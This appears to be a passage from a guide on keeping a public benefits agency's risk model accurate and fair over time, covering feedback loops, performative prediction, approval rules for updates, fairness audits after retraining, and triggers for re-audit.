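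Learning from every case is especially hard for the agency because its labels arrive three months late. Some methods adapt a model to new inputs without labels. Schirmer and colleagues report that these methods can collapse after severe changes or long use, often with no visible sign, leaving accuracy close to zero. Their alarm therefore compares the adapting model's error with the original model's error before deployment, so a gradual decline can't lower the baseline.

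The agency's best choice is probably to retrain twice a year and add an extra update after an alarm only when staff have established that the model is the cause.

### A feedback loop in two districts

Suppose the city has two districts, North and South. Each has 5,000 applications, 6% of which contain a material error. The agency can investigate 1,000 applications per round of retraining. Suppose also, for simplicity, that investigators choose applications at random within each district.

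1. By habit, the agency investigates 600 files in the North and 400 in the South. Staff find 36 errors in the North and 24 in the South.
2. The agency adds these results to its training data, which now contain one and a half times as many errors from the North.
3. The retrained model favours the district with more recorded errors. Here it divides the investigations in proportion to the square of each count, which is 1,296 to 576, so the North gets 692 investigations.
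4. Staff find more errors in the North because they look there more often, and the agency retrains the model again.

| Round | Investigations, North | Investigations, South | Errors found, North | Errors found, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 36 | 24 |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 42 | 18 |
| 3 | 835 | 165 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 962 | 38 | 58 | 2 |

By the fourth round the South has almost disappeared from the data, although its applicants make just as many mistakes. Squaring the counts is a simple way to represent a model that concentrates on the highest risks. If the model divided investigations in direct proportion to the errors found, the split would on average stay at 60 to 40, so retraining would neither worsen the original imbalance nor correct it.

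### Evidence from predictive policing

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined this kind of loop using drug crimes in Oakland, California. They applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police forces. The algorithm predicts each day's crime from the type, place and time of past recorded crimes and flags the areas with the highest predictions for extra policing.

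Oakland police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with data on the city's population and estimated that drug use was spread much more evenly. They found that a predictive policing algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. They then simulated feedback by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap between the predicted crime rate in those areas and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

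PredPol has answered such criticism by saying that its algorithm doesn't use data on race, though the locations of past arrests can carry the same pattern. A better objection is that the 20% was an assumption and that a national survey may misjudge drug use in one city. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) makes clear that Oakland never used the algorithm in this way. The Markup (2021) adds that the study did not involve the company's actual predictions, and that few independent reviews of such software exist because companies have not released their raw data.

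In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explained the loop mathematically, using an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day somebody draws a ball, and an officer goes to the matching district. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting numbers. With six red balls and four black ones at the start, the final share of red averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, although the correct share is 50%. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all visits eventually go to the district with the 11% rate, because each crime discovered there makes another visit more likely.

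Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because these reports do not depend on where the police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the district with the 11% rate gets 53.6% of visits, close to the ideal 52.4%. The distortion grows when crime rates differ more. Of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should get 56.7% of visits. It gets about 60% under the formula when both kinds of data are used, but it got every visit in simulations that used only discovered crimes.

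Ensign and colleagues propose removing some police-discovered crimes from the data before retraining. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the analyst drops 90% of the crimes they discover there. When the researchers applied this to PredPol's algorithm in simulations, its predictions were noisy but varied around the correct ratio.

The agency can get the same effect by weighting instead of discarding. In the first round it investigated 12% of applications in the North and found 36 errors, which implies 36 / 0.12 = 300 errors in total. In the South it investigated 8% and found 24 errors, which also implies 300. This correction assumes that investigators are equally thorough in both districts. It also fails if the chance of investigation in a district falls to zero, so the agency needs its random checks to keep every kind of application in the data.

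One model's decisions can also affect another model. In an example from Leest and colleagues, a company uses one model to decide which customers to contact and another to choose their promotions. A new contact policy can expose the second model to customers it has not learned to handle.

### When a warning prevents the predicted event

Besides affecting who gets examined, a prediction can change the outcome itself. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative*.

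Suppose the agency starts predicting which applicants will report their income wrongly, and staff phone 200 of those applicants a month to help. The calls reduce the number who make a mistake from 100 to 20. Comparing the predictions with outcomes then shows that 10% were right, instead of the 50% that would have been right without the calls. If the agency retrains the model on these outcomes, it learns that such applicants rarely make mistakes. Staff then stop phoning them, and the number of mistakes rises back to 100 a month.

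The agency therefore has to decide what its monitoring should measure. It could measure how accurate the predictions would be if nobody acted on them, or how many mistakes occur when staff use them as usual. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Pirracchio, Xia and colleagues (2023) compared six monitoring procedures that combined three criteria with two sources of data. Some procedures performed better than others in their simulations, so an organisation should define what it wants to estimate before choosing one.

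To estimate how often applicants make mistakes when no one calls them, the agency could leave a randomly chosen 20 of the 200 applicants uncalled each month. About ten of the 20 would make a mistake, in line with the true rate of 50%. After ten months, the agency would have 200 uncalled applicants and could estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points. Not calling them would lead to roughly eight additional mistakes a month. That may be acceptable if the agency later corrects the payments, but a hospital could hardly withhold a warning about a life-threatening infection.

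Other methods are meant to avoid withholding help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes one that tests whether a change in the data came from the model or from something external. It also describes a framework that monitors performance in specific subgroups and uses causal reasoning to account for the model's influence. This works only if the data and assumptions are enough to establish the model's effect.

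### Whether repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also study what happens if an organisation keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the data produced by its own use:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, z for a case, and D(θ*) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model with settings θ*.

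Suppose the agency sends more reminders to a group of applicants when the group's predicted error rate, p, is higher, and the actual error rate is then 12% − 0.5p. If the model predicts 12%, the actual rate is 6%. The retrained model predicts 6%, and the actual rate rises to 9%. The next two rounds of retraining lead to actual rates of 7.5% and 8.25%. The predictions eventually settle at 8%, because 12% − 0.5 × 8% is 8%.

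If applicants respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. With an actual rate of 20% − 1.5p, 8% is again the stable prediction. But if the first prediction is 9%, successive rounds of retraining move it to 6.5%, 10.25% and 4.6%, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges under certain conditions, broadly that the model's predictions don't change the data too strongly.

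Researchers have since extended these results. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes proofs of convergence for several models that influence one another, and for generative models trained partly on their own output if the share of such output is small enough. Outside favourable conditions, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms that keep learning can still achieve a form of stability if they have low *regret*, meaning that they do little worse over time than the best fixed model would have done. This result needs no assumption about how people respond.

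A stable model can still be unfair or inaccurate. If the agency investigates only the North, it finds errors only there, and retraining on those findings produces the same model.

### Testing an update before everyone depends on it

Before releasing an update, the agency tests it on two sets of labelled files. The first is a fixed set of 2,000 files from the trial month, which the developers never use for training. Testing every version on the same files lets the agency compare versions and notice when a new one has lost an ability. But these files become outdated, and developers who see the results repeatedly may start to adjust their models to them. The second set comes from recent random checks. It represents current applicants better but contains only about 670 cases after three months. If a version does poorly only on the recent files, it may be out of date, but if it does poorly only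 on the old ones, it may have lost an ability, or a change in the rules may have made the old outcomes wrong.

The next step is *silent running*, also called shadow deployment. The new model scores every application for a month while staff still see only the old model's scores. This exposes software faults and changes in workload without affecting anyone.

Silent running doesn't by itself provide the missing outcomes. In the earlier comparison, each model flagged 200 applications that the other did not, and the old model's 200 contained 40 errors. If staff investigate 50 of the 200 applications that only the new model flags and find errors in 15, the estimate for all 200 is 60 errors, with a margin of error of about 22, so the true number could be between 38 and 82. The new model is probably better, but the agency should investigate more of these applications before relying on that result.

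The next step is a *limited release*, in which the new model handles a randomly chosen 10% of applications, or 1,000 a month, and the old model handles the rest. Random assignment gives the agency two comparable groups, which Amsterdam's pilot lacked. The agency can quickly compare waiting times, complaints and how often staff overrule the model. It has to wait three months for most error rates, and 1,000 cases are too few to reveal a small difference.

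Finally, the agency needs to be able to return to the previous model. It keeps that model and the software that prepares its data, checks that both still work with the current form, and rehearses the switch. It also decides in advance what will trigger a return, such as an error rate above 13%. Because the log records which version handled each application, staff can then reopen the cases that the faulty version affected.

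### How small allowances add up

The agency might accept an update that is cheaper to run or easier to explain, even if its error rate is up to half a percentage point higher than the previous version's. But if ten updates in a row each add the full half point, the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. It exceeds the agency's 13% limit at the seventh update, even though every update passed its test. If the agency also replaces its reference data each time, its alarms will compare each version with a standard that is already lower than the original.

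Some medical trials test whether a new drug is acceptably close to an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, effectiveness can gradually decline, which medical researchers call *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for software updates. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of actual cases a model finds, and *specificity*, the share of people without the condition whom it clears. An update could be up to five points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

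These are the results for sensitivity under five approval rules:

| Approval rule | Final result when updates slowly get worse | Final result when updates alternately improve and decline | Average result when training data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Accept every update | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
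| Compare with the latest approved model | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with all approved models | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

In the first simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better. The measure that got worse alternated, so two updates in a row lowered both by 1.25 points. The rule that compared each update only with the latest approved model accepted about nine updates, and sensitivity ended more than seven points below that of the first model.

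Comparing updates only with the first model prevents much of this decline but can allow later updates to be worse than earlier ones. In the second simulation, many versions improved greatly and later ones became worse, but the rule accepted the later versions because they still beat the weak first model. Comparing each update with every approved model worked well in both simulations. Feng and colleagues also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. This made the tests stricter but slowed improvement when updates were good, as the last column shows.

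These three simulations assume that the population stays the same. In another, the relative quality of the models kept changing, so a bad update could look good for a while. Sensitivity under the strict rule ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the first model left unchanged. The difference was smaller when averaged over the whole simulation (0.687 and 0.712), but the unchanged model was still better.

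### What the frozen model adds

If the agency's error rate rises from 10% to 12% in a year of updates, the updates may have made the model worse, or the applications may have become harder. The agency can find out by also running the frozen model on current applications. If the frozen model gets 14% of them wrong, updating has lowered the error rate by two points, but if it gets 11% wrong, updating has raised the rate by one point.

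Both models should score the same newly labelled files, which played no part in training or in any decision to approve an update. Ceross and Zhu (2026) use such paired comparisons in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. Files on which the models agree do not affect the difference between their error rates, so pairing can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose both error rates are about 10%. If each model scored its own sample of 2,000 files, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.9 points. If both scored the same 2,000 files and only one model was right on 4% of them, the margin would be 0.9 points. At that rate of disagreement, the agency would need about 6,000 files to measure the difference to within half a point.

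The frozen model becomes a poor standard once the rules have changed. If its error rate reaches 20%, an update with a 15% error rate looks much better but still exceeds the agency's limit of 13%. The agency therefore requires an update's error rate to be below that limit, at most half a percentage point above the best approved version's, and at most one point above the frozen model's. It also checks each group separately, because updating can widen or narrow the gaps between groups while the overall error rate improves.

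### Permission granted in advance

Regulators have traditionally reviewed one version of a medical device and required a new review for important changes. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers describe changes to learning software in advance. Congress explicitly authorized this approach in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for AI devices in December 2024.

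In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The plan can cover both updates that people install and those that software makes automatically.

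An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and noted in its January 2021 action plan that the manufacturer had included a predetermined change control plan.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. Under Article 15(4), these systems must be designed to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and any feedback loops that remain must be addressed.

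The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but under the AI Act the provider of a benefit system generally carries out its own conformity assessment, so it partly approves its own plan. A precise plan at least makes it possible to check later whether the provider followed it. The city agency's plan could allow retraining twice a year on the same inputs and moving the threshold within the range 0.55 to 0.60. Adding a new input or including students would require a new assessment.

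### Leaving approval to an automatic rule

An automatic rule is fast and treats every update the same way. If the organisation sets it before seeing any results, managers can't relax the standard for a version they want to release. But delaying updates can keep a worse version in use. When training data accumulated in Feng and colleagues' simulations, accepting every update gave an average sensitivity of 0.92, compared with 0.83 under the strict rule.

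A rule can also choose among approval strategies as evidence arrives. Feng's 2020 method starts with several strategies, multiplies each one's weight by e^(−λ × loss) after every period and rescales the weights to add up to one. With λ = 1.6, two equally weighted strategies with losses of 0.10 and 0.20 would have weights of 54% and 46% after one period. The method can also decline to make a prediction, in which case an employee at the city agency would get the file without a score. In each of Feng's four simulations, the version that chose among 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy, which was not the same one in all four. On the hospital data, accepting every update gave a slightly lower loss, but Feng considers that too risky in practice.

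These methods depend on correct labels from a representative sample, and a feedback loop can make these unavailable. They also need some limit on how much the data change. A rule leaves out anything that nobody has written into it, such as 40 complaints about investigators who contact employers. Developers can also adapt their proposals to pass the test. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have sometimes changed medical products mainly to hinder competitors or extend patents.

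Human approval can also fail, because a busy manager may sign whatever the developers submit. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic rule in their study can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest letting a rule handle routine updates, with a thorough expert review every couple of years.

The city agency updates its model only twice a year, so automatic approval would save it little time. Its software can automatically reject an update that fails a test or restore the previous version, but the head of benefits has to approve each release. A company that updates a device every week would gain more from automatic approval, and would also reach its tenth small allowance within three months.

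## Auditing a system that has been updated

An audit describes one version of a system and the cases it handled in one period. Suppose an auditor examines the city agency's model in March. Among applicants whose files contain no error, the model flags 29% of platform workers and 4% of employees. In July the agency releases a retrained model. The March figures may not hold for the new version.

### Whether updating narrowed the gap

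Ceross and Zhu use their paired comparison, in which the updated and frozen models score the same fresh cases, to judge a whole series of updates. In each reporting period, the auditor measures the gap between two groups under each model, whichever group is worse off, and calculates

change = average over all periods of (size of the updated model's gap − size of the frozen model's gap)

A negative result means that updating reduced the gap. The auditor does this separately for the *false-positive rate*, the share of error-free applications that the model flags, and the *true-positive rate*, the share of applications with an error that it flags. For the agency's false-positive rates, with gaps in percentage points, the result might be:

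| Half-year | Frozen model's gap | Updated model's gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 18 | −6 |
| Second | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| Third | 24 | 29 | +5 |
| Average | 24 | 23 | −1 |

Updating reduced the gap by one point on average. But in the latest half-year, the gap was five points wider than it would have been without updating, so the auditor should report the gap for each period as well as the average.

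### How small samples distort the comparison

Suppose a model treats two groups identically, but one sample shows the first group three points worse off and the next shows it three points better off. These errors cancel if the auditor averages the signed gaps, but averaging only their sizes gives a gap of three points instead of zero.

This exaggeration is greatest when the true gap is small, so subtracting one model's gap from the other's doesn't remove it. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of five points. These are the average results, in percentage points, when the larger group supplies four times as many cases as the smaller one:

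| Cases from the smaller group, per period | Frozen model's gap (truly 0) | Updated model's gap (truly 5) | Estimated increase (truly 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.05 |

Even with 2,500 cases per period, the audit understates the harm by about two-fifths on average. By the same arithmetic, if an update removed a five-point gap, the audit would show a reduction of only about three points.

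The bias shrinks with more cases in each period, but not with more periods. Over ten periods the estimates vary only about a third as much as over one, but they still average 3.05, so the usual 95% interval narrows around the wrong number. In simulations of the last row over ten periods, the interval contained the true value in only 12% of audits, although 58% of the audits correctly concluded that the gap had grown.

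The agency's 24-point gap between platform workers and employees is large enough that this bias hardly matters. The gap between employees and pensioners is only about one point, and chance could easily produce a gap several times that size in a sample of a few hundred files.

Obtaining labels is a bigger obstacle. About 160 of the 1,000 applications that platform workers submit each month contain an error. To compare true-positive rates using 500 such applications, the agency would have to investigate about 3,125 applications from platform workers, more than three months' worth. It would have to investigate only about 600 to find 500 without errors, so it can audit needless flags far more easily than missed errors.

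### More verdicts and more mistakes

An auditor who wants a yes-or-no answer needs a margin, the smallest change worth reporting. Ceross and Zhu use half a percentage point as an example. If the whole interval lies below −0.5, the auditor declares a reduction, and if it lies above +0.5, an increase. If the whole interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5, the auditor declares that any change is within the margin. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

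An audit's conclusion can depend on how the auditor builds the confidence interval. A common method, the *percentile bootstrap*, resamples the audit's cases thousands of times, recalculates the result for each sample and takes the middle 95% of the results. The *basic bootstrap* uses the same samples but reflects the interval around the original estimate. Suppose the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to 0. Because that interval includes 0, the audit is inconclusive. The basic interval runs from −4 to −0.8, which excludes 0, so an auditor using it would declare a reduction.

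Ceross and Zhu tested both methods on 2,000 simulated audits of 20 updating histories. Each audit covered ten periods of 1,250 cases. These are the results for true-positive rates:

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Wrong verdicts as a share of all verdicts | 3.7% | 10.3% |

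The basic interval gave nearly five times as many correct verdicts as the percentile interval and 14 times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of its wrong verdicts were for reductions that had not occurred. In one audit, updating had widened the gap by 2.1 points, while the sample suggested a fall of 1.9. The percentile interval was inconclusive, but the basic interval led to a verdict of reduction. That result was so close to the margin that a recalculation with far more draws could not settle which side it was on.

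These results don't show that the percentile method is always safer. Across 64 other simulated settings, the basic interval contained the true change less often than the percentile interval in 41 and more often in 19. All the updating histories came from one simulator and one simple type of model. An organisation could abuse the choice of method by trying both and publishing the one that gives the verdict it wants. Many audits were inconclusive even though each used 12,500 labelled cases, so an agency that commissions a smaller audit should expect an inconclusive result, and it can't present one as evidence that updating did no harm.

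### What the audit report has to state

Ceross and Zhu list five elements that a report needs. The agency could fill them in like this:

| Element | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Average change in the false-positive gap between platform workers and employees, compared with the frozen model, over three half-years of equal weight |
| Audit data | How staff drew the files and established the outcomes, the number of files for each group and outcome, and how often the two models agreed |
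| Uncertainty | The estimate, its 95% interval, the method behind the interval and the reasons why that method suits this comparison |
| Decision | The margin, which the agency fixed and justified before seeing any results, and the verdict, including "inconclusive" |
| Group results | Both models' rates for platform workers and for employees |

The audit's target has to include the weights given to records. Ceross and Zhu used American census records to compare updated and frozen models that predicted employment for Black and white people in 29 states. Updating reduced the gap in false-positive rates by 0.69 percentage points when every record counted equally, but the same predictions showed an increase of 0.53 points when each record counted for the number of people it represented. A report that gave only the unweighted change in the gap would have presented updating as an improvement, even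 though it raised the false-positive rate for Black people in both calculations, by 0.56 points unweighted and 1.06 points weighted. The agency faces the same choice of weights because its random checks oversample some applications.

Nobody has yet tried the five-part list in a real audit. It is still a useful minimum, because if any part is missing, a reader can't tell what the verdict covers.

### Whether an update stayed within its purpose

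Some questions about an update can be answered without outcome labels. When the agency retrains its model for the new rules on business costs, it intends to change only decisions about the self-employed. To check this, it can run the old and new models on applications from people who are not self-employed and count how many decisions differ.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, turn this into a formal test. Before training, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of a description of the cases the update is meant to affect, so that nobody can redraw the boundary later. Any changed decision outside that boundary counts as *leakage*. If 2% of the decisions outside it had changed, the chance of finding no change in a random sample of 149 of them would be 0.98^149, or just under 5%. A test that the developer can check continuously needs 172 cases if none of the decisions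 has changed. A method that gives a bound for every possible limit at once needs 451. The agency receives about 8,000 applications a month from people who are not self-employed, so it could finish either test within two days.

Usama and Qadir then found substantial leakage in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training one model on medical questions changed 22% of its answers to medical questions and 10% of its answers on other subjects. Nearly 8% of the answers on other subjects switched from right to wrong or the reverse, but accuracy on those subjects rose by about one point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. Another update trained models to classify science and technology news as business, which was always option C in the training examples. The models also began choosing C on unrelated questions.

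Also training the new models to reproduce the old model's decisions on unlabelled cases cut leakage to between a third and a seventh of its previous level, and many of these updates passed at a 5% limit. But the test works only for clear decisions. In open-ended conversation, running an unchanged model in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies, so no update could pass.

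An update can also have a low overall leakage rate but a large effect on one group. Leakage of 2% among the agency's 8,000 outside applications means 160 changed decisions. If all 160 concern platform workers, the update has changed 16% of that group's decisions, so the agency has to test each group separately. The limits also add up over successive updates. After five updates that each pass at 2%, the agency can guarantee only that at most 10% of decisions outside all the declared boundaries differ from the original model's.

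### Changes that leave an audited result intact

An audit would stay valid for longer if the auditor could identify in advance which updates would preserve its result. Ajarra and Basu (2026) study this problem in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*. The model's owner tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for models in that family with the same value of the audited property as the current model.

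Their main example is *statistical parity*, the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a given decision. The agency's model flags 34% of platform workers and 6% of employees, a difference of 28 points. An update that flags different people but the same share of each group preserves this difference. So does one that flags 44% of platform workers and 16% of employees, although 600 more people a month would face an investigation. An update can therefore preserve the audited property and still do harm that the auditor didn't measure.

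To work out how many cases such an audit needs, Ajarra and Basu define a *statistical parity dimension*, which measures how many different gaps a family of models can produce. Take two platform workers and one employee. A model can flag or pass each of them, which gives eight patterns. Flagging nobody and flagging everybody both produce a gap of zero, and it makes no difference which platform worker the model flags, so the eight patterns produce only five distinct gaps (100, 50, 0, −50 and −100 points). The dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of distinct gaps, here about 2.3. The corresponding measure for learning the model itself, the *VC dimension*, is 3 because learning has to distinguish all eight patterns.

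The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. A more flexible family therefore costs more to audit. For a finite list of models, the paper's formula is

cases ≈ (18 / ε²) × ln(8 × number of models / δ)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 possible models, an error of five points and δ = 5%, this gives about 86,000 cases. It is a worst-case figure and only a rough guide, but it is far above the 1,500 or so that would be enough to measure one model to the same precision with two equal groups. Doubling the list to 2,000 models adds only about 5,000 cases. The agency wouldn't have to investigate any of them, since statistical parity depends only on whom the model flags.

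If the family of possible models has no limit on its complexity, no number of cases is enough for an audit. This favours narrow update plans. An auditor can test the agency's existing model at every threshold from 0.55 to 0.60, but can't give any assurance about whatever model the agency might choose next.

The experiments offer limited support. Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with two more complex kinds on two small public datasets. They state that the error in statistical parity stayed below 0.5 percentage points, but their summary lists errors of 2.3 and 0.8 points with 1,000 cases. The theory also assumes that the owner discloses the family of replacement models. An owner may change a model after it has passed an audit, and a certificate alone won't reveal the change.

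### When the supplier changes the model

An organisation may not know that a model it uses has changed. The city agency controls its own flagging model, but it might rent the second model, which reads applicants' documents, from a company that runs it remotely.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit of a model rented from a provider stays valid. Language models received a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each test, Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The 36 names indicated gender and one of six origins, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard and Oxford, or less prestigious. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

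The preference for elite universities persisted. Their graduates received more money on average in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. In October 2026 Facchini also tested six models on six pitches and found a clear preference in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Only GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name a year later. With the same prompts, its average premium for an elite university had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and its preference for French names over White American ones had apparently disappeared. With so few names, no single change was statistically certain, but a joint test of nine effects showed that the overall pattern had changed. Results were about the same five weeks later, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation.

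Founders from elite universities were seven percentage points more likely to receive funding from DeepSeek's model in 2025, and 33 points more likely with its newer model in 2026. But among founders who received funding, the difference in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who measured only those amounts would have reported an improvement.

None of the four models from 2025 has a long future, and the providers' notice periods were short:

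| Model | What happened | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | None stated | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 (Mistral) | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (through Together AI) | Removed on 14 May 2026 from the service that Facchini had used | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found |

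OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google also began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a list of changes on its website, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have seen that list. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

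Facchini concludes that bias is a property of a class of models, while audit evidence applies only to one model on one date. The claim about evidence is well supported, but the claim about bias rests on a single kind of decision and a single preference. Facchini considered that preference suitable for the test partly because it was large and present in every model, so its persistence is less surprising. The apparent loss of the preference for French names suggests that other biases may not last, even in one model. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data and didn't record which model version answered in 2025. Each 2026 model was rerun only once on the same pitch, so the large rise in Claude Fable 5.1's premium within five weeks could be a real change or normal variation.

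An agency can still use results from related models to decide what to look for. If five document-reading models misread payslips from delivery companies, the agency should test a sixth for the same fault, but it has to measure the size of the problem in that model separately.

### When to audit again

The agency needs both yearly audits and audits triggered by particular events. A yearly audit is easy to plan and can reveal slow changes that nobody noticed. But if a change at a random point in the year raises the agency's error rate from 10% to 20% and no alarm goes off, the system will make about 6,000 additional wrong decisions before the next audit, which is six months away on average. An audit triggered by an event can come much sooner, but only if somebody notices the event. GPT-4.1 changed without a change of name, so a rule based on announcements would not have triggered an audit.

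*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, recommends checking elements more often the faster they change. An auditor might examine an organisation's management once or twice a year and its models more often. Each certificate should name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and lose its full status when one of them changes materially. The report acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger recertification.

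*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) requires recertification when accuracy falls below a set limit or when the data distribution or the model's architecture changes by more than 30%. Such a threshold doesn't transfer easily to other systems. The city agency reaches its 13% error limit when platform workers replace employees in only 12.5% of all applications, so a 30% threshold would trigger recertification far too late.

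A sensitive trigger also produces false alarms. Suppose a harmful change occurs in one week out of 50, and a trigger detects 80% of these changes but also goes off in 5% of normal weeks. Only about a quarter of its alarms will be real. *ARC-2* (2026) recommends pairing unreliable triggers with inexpensive responses. The agency can start with a quick check and begin a full audit only if that check confirms the problem.

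| Trigger | Threshold | First response | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model or new input | Any | Compare it with the frozen model on the same files | Before release |
| Moved decision threshold | Any move | Recalculate flags and errors for each group | If it leaves the range 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Decisions changed outside an update's purpose | Test can't confirm a rate below 2% in every group | Hold the update and read the changed files | If the agency still wants to release it |
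| Case mix | Platform workers above 18% or self-employed above 21% | Recalculate the error rate within a week | If the upper end of the estimate exceeds 13% |
| Error rate, overall or for one group | Betting test reaches €100 | Check more files at random | If the latest cases confirm the rise |
| Gap in error rates between platform workers and employees | Test indicates more than 29 points | Check both groups' rates separately | If either group is worse off than at launch |
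| Needless investigations of platform workers | Above 27% of their applications | Look for a data fault | If no fault explains the rise |
| Benefit rules or eligible applicants | Any change | Handle the affected cases without the model | Once new labelled cases are available |
| Rented model | Shutdown notice, redirection or changed version record | Rerun 500 stored documents the same day | If more than 10 answers differ, or before moving to a successor |
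| Time | 12 months since the last full audit | None | Always |

The limit of ten answers for the rented model allows for ordinary variation. When Usama and Qadir ran unchanged models in different batches, 0.7% to 0.9% of the decisions changed, which would be about four or five documents out of 500. The agency should also rerun the 500 documents every month, because a supplier can change a model without announcing it.

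## Organising an independent review

When one of these triggers requires a full audit, the city agency needs an independent reviewer who doesn't rely on its approval. Otherwise, the people who chose the measures and tolerances would be the only ones checking them.

National audit offices, which check how governments spend public money, have written guidance for such reviews. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a framework in 2020 and updated it in 2023, according to Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, a list of questions from the Norwegian office. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the German office, describes an accompanying tool that builds a questionnaire for each audit. The *AI auditing tool* from the British National Audit Office (NAO) presents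 a catalogue by the same five offices and Brazil's. The catalogue covers every stage from governance to changes and monitoring in live use.

The agency's reviewer can turn this advice into ten steps:

| Step | Evidence sought | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question and the standard | A written question, with limits, dates and model versions | Nobody can say what the model should achieve |
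| 2. Secure access | A signed right to see the log, code, models, files and staff | The agency chooses the files |
| 3. Reconstruct decisions | Stored inputs and versions that reproduce each score | A missing record or a different score |
| 4. Recompute the reported measures | The reviewer's own results from individual records | A published figure that nobody can reproduce |
| 5. Repeat the sensitivity test | Results for recent cases and for changes the reviewer chose | An error rate above 13% inside the operating range |
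| 6. Replay a known fault | The time of the alarm and the name of whoever received it | No alarm, or an alarm on undamaged data too |
| 7. Trace past alarms | A dated decision and corrected cases for each alarm | An alarm that staff closed without a reason |
| 8. Hear affected people | Accounts from applicants and front-line staff | A harm that no measure covers |
| 9. Publish | A report with its scope, methods and limits | The agency can veto or delay it |
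| 10. Return to check | New test results for each fault | Only a plan or a promise |

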